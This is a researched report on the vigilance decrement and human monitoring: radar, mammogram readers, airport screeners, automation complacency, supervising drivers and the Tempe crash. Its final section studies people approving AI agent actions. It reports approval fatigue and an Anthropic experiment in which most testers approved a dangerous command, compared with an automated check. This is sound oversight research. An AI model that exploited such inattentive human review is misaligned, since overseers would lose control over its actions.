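Meditation could in principle help with any monitoring task, because many forms train people to keep their attention on one thing. In 2010 MacLean and colleagues reported that intensive meditation training improved both visual discrimination and vigilance. But the training took about five hours a day for three months, and the comparison group was on a waiting list, which does not control for expectation or time spent on a retreat. Few employers could offer anything similar, and ten minutes of meditation a day might have no effect.

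The case for video games is weaker. People who play action games often score well on attention tests, but this may be because people with quick attention are more likely to take up the games. Action games also reward fast responses to frequent events, while a vigil requires a person to wait. Before using games as training, an employer should look for a randomized comparison with an equally engaging activity, in which both groups are then tested on an unfamiliar vigil.

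### Choosing watchers

Researchers have long looked for a personality type suited to monitoring, and have studied introverts in particular. The results have been so mixed that Harry Koelega subtitled his 1992 review of extraversion and vigilance "30 years of inconsistencies".

A test that correlates only weakly with performance is of little use for hiring. If the depot hires the higher-scoring half of its applicants, their later performance will exceed the average by about 0.8 standard deviations times the test's correlation with that performance. If hit rates vary between people with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a personality test with a correlation of 0.2 would raise the average hit rate by 1.6 points, and a work sample with a correlation of 0.7 by 5.6 points.

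A work sample tests applicants on the job itself. Buser's results with airport screeners suggest that about 100 planted parcels would roughly separate stronger applicants from weaker ones. At 12 planted parcels an hour, the test would take about eight hours. Selecting people whose performance declines little over time would take far longer.

The depot would also struggle to identify who most needs a bonus. In Chidharom and colleagues' experiment, the reliability of individual gains from incentives was only 0.51 to 0.66.

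The table rates each remedy as a way to improve a watch like the depot's.

| Remedy | Level | Slope | Evidence | Duration | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small regular payments | Higher | No clear change | Moderate | While money is at stake | More false alarms if only hits pay |
| One large stake at an unknown time | Probably higher | Flatter after practice | Weak, with 18 people per group | Tested for ten minutes | Anxiety about losing the money |
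| Caffeine when rested | Faster responses, perhaps more hits | Unclear | Moderate | At least two hours | Poor sleep afterward |
| Caffeine after a night without sleep | Higher | Unclear | Fairly strong | Several hours | Hides the need for sleep |
| Modafinil after a night without sleep | Higher | Unclear | Moderate | At least eight hours | Overconfidence and side effects |
| tDCS | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Weak | Unknown | Skin irritation, wasted money |
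| Practice on the same task | Higher | Little change | Moderate | Unknown | Gains may not transfer |
| Intensive meditation | Possibly higher | Unclear | Weak | Unknown | Months of training for little gain |
| Selection by work sample | Higher | Little change | Moderate | While differences between people last | Rejecting good watchers after too few signals |

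## Checking laboratory findings against real jobs

Most of the evidence comes from volunteers, often students, watching for signals that had no real consequences. Professionals might decline less because they are skilled and care about the result, but few researchers have checked. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in one medical database but only four of people doing their real jobs. Two of these concerned radar operators, one baggage screeners and one radiologists. The count of four is slightly low because it leaves out at least one airport study, but studies of people at work are still rare by comparison.

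### Hancock's critique

The psychologist Peter Hancock doubts that the laboratory decrement reveals a natural limit on attention. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, calls it "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm that a treatment causes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a vigil, someone else makes the watcher monitor a display. Hancock calls this "enforced monitoring".
2. Under these conditions, detection falls for a time.
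3. The fall need not mean that the watcher's capacity has shrunk. Hancock prefers to describe it as growing inattention, an "invigilant" increment.
4. The conditions of the vigil therefore create the decrement, and different conditions might not.

The first step describes laboratory vigils well. In Grier's experiment, for example, students playing factory inspectors had to sit alone in a soundproof room. The third step fits the experiments in which a reward partly restored performance, though depletion could still explain some of the loss.

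Wartime radar observers are better evidence than accidents that the vigilance decrement occurs in real jobs. Their detection was already falling during watches before Norman Mackworth built his clock for laboratory tests. Hemmerich and colleagues note that inattention causes almost a third of fatal road accidents, and they cite similar failures on railways, in aviation and at security checkpoints. But an accident shows only that someone missed something, not that people miss more as a watch goes on.

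Hancock also blames "modern, evolving technical environments", and a radar patrol is enforced monitoring too, so even that case doesn't refute him. His argument implies that people who control their own pace and breaks should decline much less, which could be tested.

### Reading mammograms in opposite orders

Breast screening in England comes close to a real-world test of the vigilance decrement. Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, typically in batches of about 35. If both readers work through a batch in the same order and their attention fades, both will be less attentive to the last women's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the two readers would catch more cancers if they worked in opposite orders.

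Software at 46 screening centers randomly assigned 37,688 batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders by their readers. The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they used the same order. The plausible range for the effect of using opposite orders was from 2 fewer to 4 more cancers detected per 10,000 women, which rules out the increase of 5 that the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

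This result is only indirect evidence about the decrement, because the study tested a remedy. The researchers therefore also made an unplanned comparison of each first reader's decisions early and late in a batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were nearly the same at the 40th case as at the first. The share of women the reader wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent. Reading 40 cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for most of a laboratory decline to occur.

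Just under 1 percent of events were signals, about the same as in the running example, so rarity alone doesn't guarantee a steep decline. But readers saw images from only one or two women a minute, while the parcel watcher sees ten parcels a minute.

### Longer sessions and missed cancers

The trial counted only the cancers that screening found. In the 2024 study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used data on 1,069,566 of the women and added 2,046 cancers that were found through symptoms within three years. They also joined consecutive batches into longer sessions and treated 20 minutes without a decision as a break. This let them follow readers through up to 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours.

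The share of cancers detected did not fall significantly. Recalls fell from 4.7 percent at the start to 3.2 percent at the 200th case, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The criterion rose while d′ did not clearly change. Readers who read a batch in reverse order showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end cannot explain it. The pattern also held among sessions of similar length, which means it did not arise just because faster readers worked longer.

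Detection could still decline slightly. The odds ratio for detecting cancer is 0.998 for every five additional cases, with a plausible range of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, this compounds to a relative fall of about 4 percent, with a range from an 11 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. Mackworth's drop from 85 to 75 percent was a relative fall of 12 percent, so the data make a decline that steep unlikely.

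The paper contrasts its result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, in which detected cancers fell by 5 percent over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19 percent. The Norwegian study may have had more cases at some positions or less variation, but its 5 percent fall in detected cancers is close to the English estimate of 4 percent.

Caution alone could produce a fall of this size. Under the bell-curve model, a reader who catches 80 percent of cancers and then becomes more cautious, cutting recalls from 4.7 to 3.2 percent, will catch about 75 percent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the real loss is smaller because English readers start by recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer. They recommend letting readers work for as long as they choose, up to about 200 cases, with few interruptions.

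### Baggage screeners who worked longer

Airport screeners have less control, because passengers are waiting for their bags. For *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues got permission for 22 screeners at an international airport to exceed the usual 20-minute limit. For four months, these screeners could inspect images for up to an hour in a room away from the checkpoint. Another 19 kept to about 20 minutes.

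The two groups caught almost the same share of planted threats, 85.5 and 85.7 percent. In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate stayed steady when images came at a low or average rate, but fell over time when they came quickly. Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in an earlier airport study, which Buser and colleagues describe. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

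Screeners in the 2023 study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. Data from the later minutes therefore came partly from people who felt able to continue, which could hide a decline in performance. In a survey, 15 of the screeners said on average that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32 minutes.

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, found a decline in detection within ordinary sessions of about 20 minutes. They analyzed 642,035 images with planted threats, inspected by 1,482 screeners over two years. The hit rate fell during a session both at noisy checkpoints and in a quiet room, and it fell faster when screeners were busier. But their model implies a loss of only about one percentage point over 20 minutes, from a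 hit rate of about 87 percent.

The airport's system did not record false alarms, so the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more cautious or less sensitive. As a session went on, however, screeners spent less time on the threats they missed, which suggests they were ending their searches sooner. In both this study and Buser's, differences between screeners mattered much more than time on task.

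### Jobs in which people decline more

Wartime radar remains the classic case of vigilance declining on the job. According to the 2024 breast-screening paper, a Royal Air Force report from 1944 found that operators' performance fell after 30 minutes when they were searching for submarines and after 45 minutes when they were searching for aircraft. The report gives few details of its methods and omits the number of operators. A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic displays and found no decline in 16 radar operators.

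Vigilance may also decline in camera surveillance. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) cite research in which camera operators detected fewer threats over time, and studies in which lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite research in which experienced camera operators were less prone to a decline when reviewing a test film. Neither job is among the four that the 2024 paper counts as studied in real working conditions.

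Findings from inspection jobs also vary. Hartley and colleagues reported in 1989 that people searching for noxious weeds from aircraft got worse at spotting them over several hours. In 1995, Spencer and Schurman found no decline in the performance of inspectors who spent four hours using electric currents to test metal for flaws at their own pace.

### What differs between the laboratory and the job

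The table compares a typical laboratory vigil with two real jobs and the depot's parcel watch.

| Feature | Laboratory vigil | Breast screening | Airport X-ray screening | Parcel watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | Usually none | A delayed cancer diagnosis | A weapon on an aircraft | An oversized parcel gets through |
| Experience | Minutes of practice | At least 5,000 women's images a year | About three years, in Buser's study | Varies |
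| Pace | Experimenter sets it | Reader sets it | Screener sets it, within a time limit | Belt sets it |
| Breaks | Usually none | Reader chooses | Usually after about 20 minutes | Roster sets them |
| Signals | One known type | Several familiar types | Many types, some unfamiliar | One known type |
| Who learns of a miss | Experimenter, at once | Screening center, perhaps years later | Screener, if the threat was planted | Usually nobody |

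High stakes and expertise probably help, but they can't be enough, because the radar observers had both and their performance still declined. Control over pace and breaks more likely explains the breast-screening results. A reader whose mind wanders for ten seconds can look at the mammogram again, whereas a radar blip may have disappeared by then. Inspectors in many jobs also get natural pauses, and Craig noted in a review that they often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time.

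Knowing what signals look like may also protect experts. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experienced readers can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram contains something abnormal. That first impression can direct their search, so a shorter search may reduce their accuracy only slightly.

Missed signals that nobody discovers make a job look safer than it is. Even the 2024 study did not count cancers that appeared after three years or in women who had moved abroad. The problem is worse at the depot, because a bulging parcel that the watcher misses may never come back.

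Signals are similarly rare in the parcel watch and in breast screening, but mammogram readers set their own pace, while parcel watchers, like participants in laboratory vigilance tasks, do not. Managers of the parcel watch therefore shouldn't assume that their watchers will sustain their performance as well as mammogram readers do.

### Whether perfect vigilance is possible

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that nobody can achieve perfect vigilance, which they define as absolute, uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings. They give several reasons. Brain rhythms make perception slightly better and worse several times a second, and the chemical systems that support attention also fluctuate. The default mode network, which is active when the mind wanders, helps with memory and problem-solving, so the brain benefits from some time off task. People may also need to remind themselves of their goal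 periodically, which briefly takes attention away from the display.

Elite soldiers and experienced Buddhist monks can concentrate for unusually long periods. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that such people manage their attention better but still lapse when researchers measure them closely.

The conclusion that no watcher is perfect is well supported. Some of the reasons given for it matter little in practice, though, since a dip in attention lasting a fraction of a second will not hide a parcel that is in view for four seconds. More importantly, attention can fluctuate without declining, and a watcher who lapses as often in the first minute as in the last performs less well overall but does not get worse over time.

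Sharpe and Tyndall also make the stronger claim that attention declines rapidly regardless of expertise or motivation. The breast-screening and baggage studies count against this as a general rule. Some professionals show a decline, some show almost none, and many airport screeners show a noticeable decline only when they are busy.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are more careful in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accepting that not all monitoring fails in the same way and that nobody has established whether attention has a hard limit. They still argue that employers should fit jobs to people's attention, through rotation and evidence-based time limits, instead of relying on training and motivation.

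A review found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and water safety work. Many of the effects exceeded 0.70 on a measure called partial eta squared, which has been cited as evidence that time on task explained most of the variation in performance. But when researchers test the same people repeatedly, this measure leaves out stable differences between them. If every watcher lost about one percentage point, the effect could exceed 0.70 and still be too small to matter.

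Redesigning a job can be worthwhile even if detection doesn't decline steeply during a watch. The depot's watcher misses 23 percent of bad parcels at the start, which is reason enough to make the bulges easier to see.

### Testing a real watch

To find out whether its own watchers miss more bad parcels as a watch goes on, the depot should plant some in the first and last ten minutes of each watch, at random times that it keeps secret. The early and late parcels should be equally hard to spot, because if the early ones happened to be easier, detection would seem to fall when it hadn't.

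Besides the time of each parcel and the watcher's response, the depot should log who was watching, the belt speed, the type of damage in each planted parcel, every pause, and why each watch ended. After a 20-minute break, mammogram readers' recall rate returned only partway to its level at the start of the day, so the depot should also record how long each watcher had been away.

The comparison should use watches whose length the depot fixed in advance. If tired watchers can leave early, the results for the last ten minutes will come mostly from the fresher ones. Watchers who feel unwell must still be free to stop, but the depot should report how many did. It can also stagger start times across neighboring belts, so that some watchers are finishing while others are starting. Early and late periods will then cover the same hours of the day and similar parcels.

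The depot needs about 250 planted parcels in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 75 percent. If each watch includes two in the first ten minutes and two in the last, that takes 125 watches. Detecting a fall of one percentage point, like the one at Latscha's airport, would take about 18,000 planted parcels in each period, which is more than a depot could reasonably attempt.

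The depot should compare false alarms as well as hits, and analyze fast and slow belts separately. If hits hold steady while false alarms fall, more frequent breaks might only lead watchers to stop more good parcels. If hits fall only on fast belts, the depot should slow those belts or shorten the watches there. If hits fall at every speed, it should shorten the watches on all belts.

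## Assigning a person to watch an automated system

Suppose the depot installs a scanner that automatically diverts bulging parcels, and keeps the watcher to catch any it misses. If the scanner diverts 90 percent of bad parcels, the number reaching the watcher drops from 6 an hour to 0.6, or one every 100 minutes. If it diverts 99 percent, a bad parcel gets through about once every 17 hours, or once in two shifts. The watcher still has to look at 594 good parcels an hour and almost never has a reason to act.

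Each improvement in the machine therefore gives the person fewer signals to detect. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) traces warnings about this kind of work to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants and flight decks, "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge also noted that operators lose their skills while the machine does the work, and need those skills most when it fails. Drivers now face the same problem. One partially automated car needed its driver to step in only every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

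### People who stop checking

A person may miss a failure because of the vigilance decrement or because of complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each did four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

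After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Later accounts of the experiment put detection at about 33 percent with constant reliability and 82 percent with variable reliability. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that failed often, so the rarity of failures can't fully explain the difference. Constant reliability, whether high or low, seems to have led people to stop checking closely.

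In a second experiment, people only had to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when the steering and fuel tasks competed for their attention.

Failures in these sessions were still much more common than those of a good autopilot. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. People who also had flying tasks to do were less likely to notice the failure when it came late. This could be a vigilance decrement or complacency, since someone who has seen 20 minutes of faultless work has more reason to trust the machine than someone who has seen five. Because each person saw only one failure, the experiment also can't show whether any individual's performance declined.

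### Pilots who monitor

Airlines assign one of the two pilots to monitor while the other flies. They adopted this practice after Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972. The crew had become absorbed in a burned-out indicator light and did not notice the plane descending.

*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) tested how well pilots monitor an automated system. Sixteen active Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, each monitored three flight segments averaging 16.5 minutes in a full-motion simulator. The pilots had to call out as the plane neared each assigned altitude, and about every two minutes an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight.

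The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent. They made 82 percent of callouts when they were only monitoring but 42 percent when they were also talking or operating equipment. If they had made 82 percent throughout, they would have missed about 10 fewer, so distraction by other duties explains less than a third of the misses.

Mind-wandering explains some of the rest. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts on 36 percent of probes, and they seemed to time these thoughts. During approaches, 84 percent of the thoughts came in the pauses between assigned altitudes, and they did no visible harm. During arrivals, where one altitude follows directly after another, pilots had made 91 percent of callouts when they reported being on task at the next probe, but only 68 percent when they reported being off task.

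Casner and Schooler found no significant decline from the first callout in a segment to the third. But they had only about 47 callouts at each position, so chance alone would typically shift the difference by about nine percentage points. They could easily have missed a fall like the one on Mackworth's clock. The pilots also knew roughly when each callout was due, unlike a person waiting for an unexpected failure.

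### Drivers who supervise a car

The clearest decline comes from simulated driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people supervise an automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards the automation might miss. Their detection of hazards fell steeply, their responses slowed, and they rated the task as demanding and distressing.

The same researchers ran a follow-up with 60 drivers, mostly of student age. The simulated car drove itself at 60 miles an hour along a straight, foggy road, passing 15 or 30 stopped cars a minute. About 5 percent of those stuck out slightly into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. They detected fewer of these when they passed more cars a minute or when cars appeared unpredictably on either side. Detection fell mostly between the first and second ten-minute periods. In Rice University's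 *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee says that drivers must stay alert but that the research "clearly shows that is not happening".

The follow-up is weaker evidence about real roads than that suggests. False alarms fell along with hits, and 10 percent of the cars in the practice drive had been hazards, so drivers had reason to start out expecting too many hazards. The researchers reported a loss of sensitivity, but they measured it with A′, which can fall just because drivers become more reluctant to report a hazard. Each stopped car appeared for a third of a second and vanished more than a second and a half before the driver would have reached it, whereas a real obstacle would have stayed in view and grown larger. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks in published driving experiments,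 and recommended studies with more features of real driving.

Later work has addressed parts of this gap. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) bases its finding on a direct comparison of the two kinds of driving. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues) tested drivers on real roads and tracked their vigilance with a separate detection task. That task measures how readily drivers react to its own signals, which may differ from how readily they notice the car making a mistake.

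Repeated use matters too. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people take the same 25-minute simulated city commute five times. In one of their two studies, the car sometimes reached a limit and alerted the driver to take over, with four seconds' warning. These alerts helped keep drivers monitoring and improved how they intervened. But the researchers found the number of critical responses alarming when the car failed without warning, even though a camera system tracked where drivers looked.

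That system followed current European standards. It warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds out of 30. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 70 meters in 5 seconds, so a driver could miss a pedestrian stepping out and not trigger a warning.

### Telling the causes apart

The vigilance decrement, complacency and distraction can each cause a person to miss the same failure, but they produce different patterns in a record of where the person looked and what else was happening. Some entries in the table are inferences from the experiments above.

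| What to examine | Vigilance decrement | Complacency | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Often still on the display | Checks become rarer | On something else when the failure comes |
| Timing of misses | More as the watch goes on | More after a long run without failures, even early in a new watch | Whenever something competes for attention |
| After a break | Detection recovers | Little change | Little change |
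| After a failure the person notices | Little lasting change | More frequent checks | Little change |
| With other tasks removed | Still declines | Improves | Improves |

Before calling someone complacent, a supervisor must decide how often that person ought to check. A watcher who looks every 20 seconds checks often enough to catch faults that stay visible for a minute, but will miss most faults that disappear after four seconds.

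Eye measurements may help to distinguish disengagement from reduced vigilance. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and accept or reject its actions, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People responded more slowly after long waits. They explored the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye measures distinguished the two conditions. Long waits may also have made the task harder, because people had to remember the direction of the previous action to judge the next one.

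### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and gave an alert only a fraction of a second before the crash. The operator had been looking down until about one second before the crash.

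The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was distracted by a phone. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators inadequately and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one, and its managers seldom reviewed the video of operators at work.

The crash alone is not enough evidence to distinguish the three causes. The operator was plainly distracted at the end, but many uneventful trips may have made it seem safe to look at a phone. The car had also been driving itself for about 19 minutes, long enough for a vigilance decrement. Recordings of earlier trips could help. If glances at the phone became more frequent from week to week, complacency would be the more likely explanation. If they became more frequent during each trip and dropped after breaks, time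 on task would be more likely. If they were as common on the first day as on the last, the operator had probably never monitored properly, and better supervision might have revealed it.

The board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact, so the crash is also poor evidence that human monitors are useless. But Uber had no reliable way of knowing whether its operators were paying attention.

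### The argument against human monitors

Critics of human monitoring can make a short argument:

1. A good automated system seldom fails.
2. People miss rare signals.
3. A human monitor therefore adds little safety.

The depot with the 99 percent scanner illustrates this argument. Suppose a miss is as bad as 28 false alarms and the watcher's d′ is 2.5. With signals this rare, the best criterion is about 2.3, and a watcher who used it would catch only about 14 percent of the bad parcels that the scanner let through. A bad parcel would then escape every 19 hours, instead of every 17 without a watcher. A watcher who kept the old criterion of 0.5 would catch 77 percent, but would stop more than 500 good parcels for each bad one caught.

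But failures that are rare for one watcher may be common for the organization. A company with 100 such belts lets through 6 bad parcels an hour. Failures may also cluster, for example when the scanner's lens is dirty or a customer introduces new packaging. The depot could put a watcher on the belt only during those periods, when signals are more common.

People tend to miss rare signals, but how often they do depends heavily on the signal and the job. Casner and Schooler's pilots made three-quarters of their callouts, and people in the 1993 experiment detected failures well when they had no other task.

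The two premises also aren't enough to establish the conclusion. A monitor who catches only half of all failures still halves the harm, provided the false alarms don't do too much harm themselves. This benefit shrinks if the machine and the person tend to miss the same cases, such as a dark parcel on a dark belt. It can disappear if managers accept a less reliable machine because someone is watching it. Wang and Pinto note that safety analyses have traditionally treated the operator only as a safeguard against the system's hazards, although operators fail too. An analyst who assumes that the depot's watcher catches everything would predict no escaped parcels, when the true figure might be one every 19 hours.

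### Alarms, salience, slow failures and active duties

Designers can weaken the argument by changing what the monitor has to do. With an alarm, the monitor responds to a sound instead of searching for rare failures. But an alarm works only for failures that the machine can recognize, and Nkusi's drivers still responded badly to the others. The Tempe car had no timely alarm because its software misinterpreted what its sensors had detected. In such cases, an independent sensor is more useful than a warning from the system that has failed.

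Making failures easier to notice can help as much. If a side view of the belt raised d′ from 2.5 to 4.0, a watcher using the best criterion would catch about 70 percent of the parcels that the scanner missed, instead of 14 percent. One would then escape about every 56 hours. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), drivers did visual tasks of different lengths before seeing a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect whether, or how fast, they detected an imminent hazard ahead. This suggests that an obvious danger can capture attention once a driver looks back at the road, but that does not help a driver who looks back too late.

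A person monitoring a system has several chances to notice a slow failure. Suppose they glance at a gauge every 20 seconds and catch a visible fault on 77 percent of glances. A fault that lasts 4 seconds coincides with a glance one time in five, so they catch it about 15 percent of the time. A fault that lasts 60 seconds gets three glances, and if these are independent, they catch it about 99 percent of the time. The glances may not be independent, because someone who has dismissed a small drift once may dismiss it again. In 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed during its approach. According to Casner and Schooler, the speed was in plain view of four pilots, and none of them noticed.

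Active duties can keep the monitor engaged. In adaptive task allocation, the system temporarily returns an automated task to the person, when a model predicts that monitoring will suffer or when performance drops. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that both methods improved monitoring. A sense of responsibility may also matter. When the autopilot was doing most of the work, Casner and Schooler's pilots reported unrelated thoughts on 41 percent of probes as the monitoring pilot and 21 percent as the flying pilot, though they spent similar amounts of time talking and operating equipment in both roles.

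The watcher's duties should be part of the task being monitored. Pilots missed far more callouts when radio calls and other work interrupted them. At the depot, the watcher could decide on each parcel first, and the scanner could then check the decision. Sellen and Horvitz recommend considering this reversal, in which the machine monitors the person. The watcher would again see 6 signals an hour, and boredom would not affect the scanner's checks.

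A person who notices a failure must also respond to it. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls it a nearly universal finding that supervising drivers react more slowly the longer the car has been driving itself. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less steadily than drivers who had been steering all along.

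It is hard to predict who will take over well from an automated system. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), people who were more engaged in the task resumed manual control faster when the automation had been doing more of the work. The study did not replicate earlier findings that trust and fatigue affected how fast people took over. Employers should therefore not rely on a trust questionnaire to identify complacent monitors.

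### Testing the person and the machine together

To measure how many failures a monitor catches, an organization has to cause some. Waiting for real ones would take too long, since the 99 percent scanner fails only about ten times in 170 hours. The depot can send known bad parcels past the scanner, while a car company should use a simulator or a closed track. A failure should count as caught only if the person corrects it in time.

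Small tests reveal very little about how reliably a watcher catches failures. If a watcher catches 8 of 10 planted failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent, so the watcher could miss more than half of all failures or almost none.

Showing that a watcher rarely misses failures takes many more of them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that m is below 5 percent, the depot needs the watcher to catch 59 failures in a row, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is less than 0.05.

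| Highest acceptable miss rate | Planted failures needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the depot wants to allow one miss and still show a miss rate below 5 percent, it must plan for 93 failures from the start. It cannot run 59, see a miss and then add more until the result looks good. Even a good watcher will often fail the 59-failure test, which allows no misses, because someone who misses 2 percent of failures has only a 30 percent chance of catching 59 in a row.

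The test can also overstate the watcher's performance, because one planted failure an hour is about 17 times the real rate. Spreading the failures across many watchers and weeks reduces this problem, but the result then describes the group rather than any one person. Some failures should come after long quiet periods or while the watcher is busy with other duties, and some should trigger no alarm.

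The depot should compare the watcher with other ways to spend the same money. A second scanner that caught 90 percent of what the first one missed would let a bad parcel through about once every 170 hours, a third as often as the watcher with the side view. It would catch that many only if the two scanners fail on different parcels, so the depot should test both with the same planted failures.

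## Assigning a person to approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps chosen by a language model, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents stop before a step and ask the user to allow or refuse it. Suppose the depot uses an agent to correct parcel records and issue refunds. It makes 600 requests a week, and the watcher should refuse 6 of them, the same numbers as in the running example but over a week instead of an hour.

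An AI agent waits for an answer, whereas a conveyor belt carries a parcel away whether or not the person watching responds. The approver therefore sets the pace, as mammogram readers do, and those readers showed little decline over long sessions. However, the approver can answer without reading the request. In a monitoring task, someone who stops paying attention stops reporting signals, but an inattentive approver keeps clicking "allow" because it is nearly always the right answer and the work can't continue without it. In the records, these approvals look the same as ones the person considered. The habit may depend more on how many requests the person has already approved than on how long they have been working.

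This loss of care is usually called approval fatigue. In interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment that measured how many dangerous requests people approved. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic had changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did no harm.

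The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. They refused it about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. In relative terms, the refusal rate fell much more steeply than the detection rate in Mackworth's clock test, but it was already very low early in a session, when testers approved about five in six of these commands.

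These figures don't show why refusals fell, because Anthropic did not report how often testers refused safe commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. If testers began with a similar false-alarm rate, then either d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 while that rate stayed the same, or d′ stayed the same while the criterion rose by about 0.7 and false alarms fell to about 0.5 percent. Testers may also have read fewer prompts.

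The test environment was unfamiliar and held none of the testers' own code, so some may have seen little reason to protect it. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Their expertise is also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, while its chart, reproduced in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers.

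Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show that any individual became less careful. Anthropic has not published how it chose when the command appeared. The early and late groups are comparable if the choice was random, but if it depended on how many prompts a tester got through, the late group may have contained more people who approved quickly from the start.

### What a person adds to an automated check

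Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
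| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937) but only 5 percent of those it missed (6 of 116). If the person and the check had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. Some commands were probably hard for both the person and the check to recognize, just as some X-ray images are hard for two human screeners.

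Together, the person and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That was about half a percentage point more than the check caught alone and 76 points more than the person caught alone. These figures are for someone who approves requests all day, and a person who sees only a few serious requests might add more.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a buyer needs to know how many safe actions each method stops.

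### Reviewers over several months

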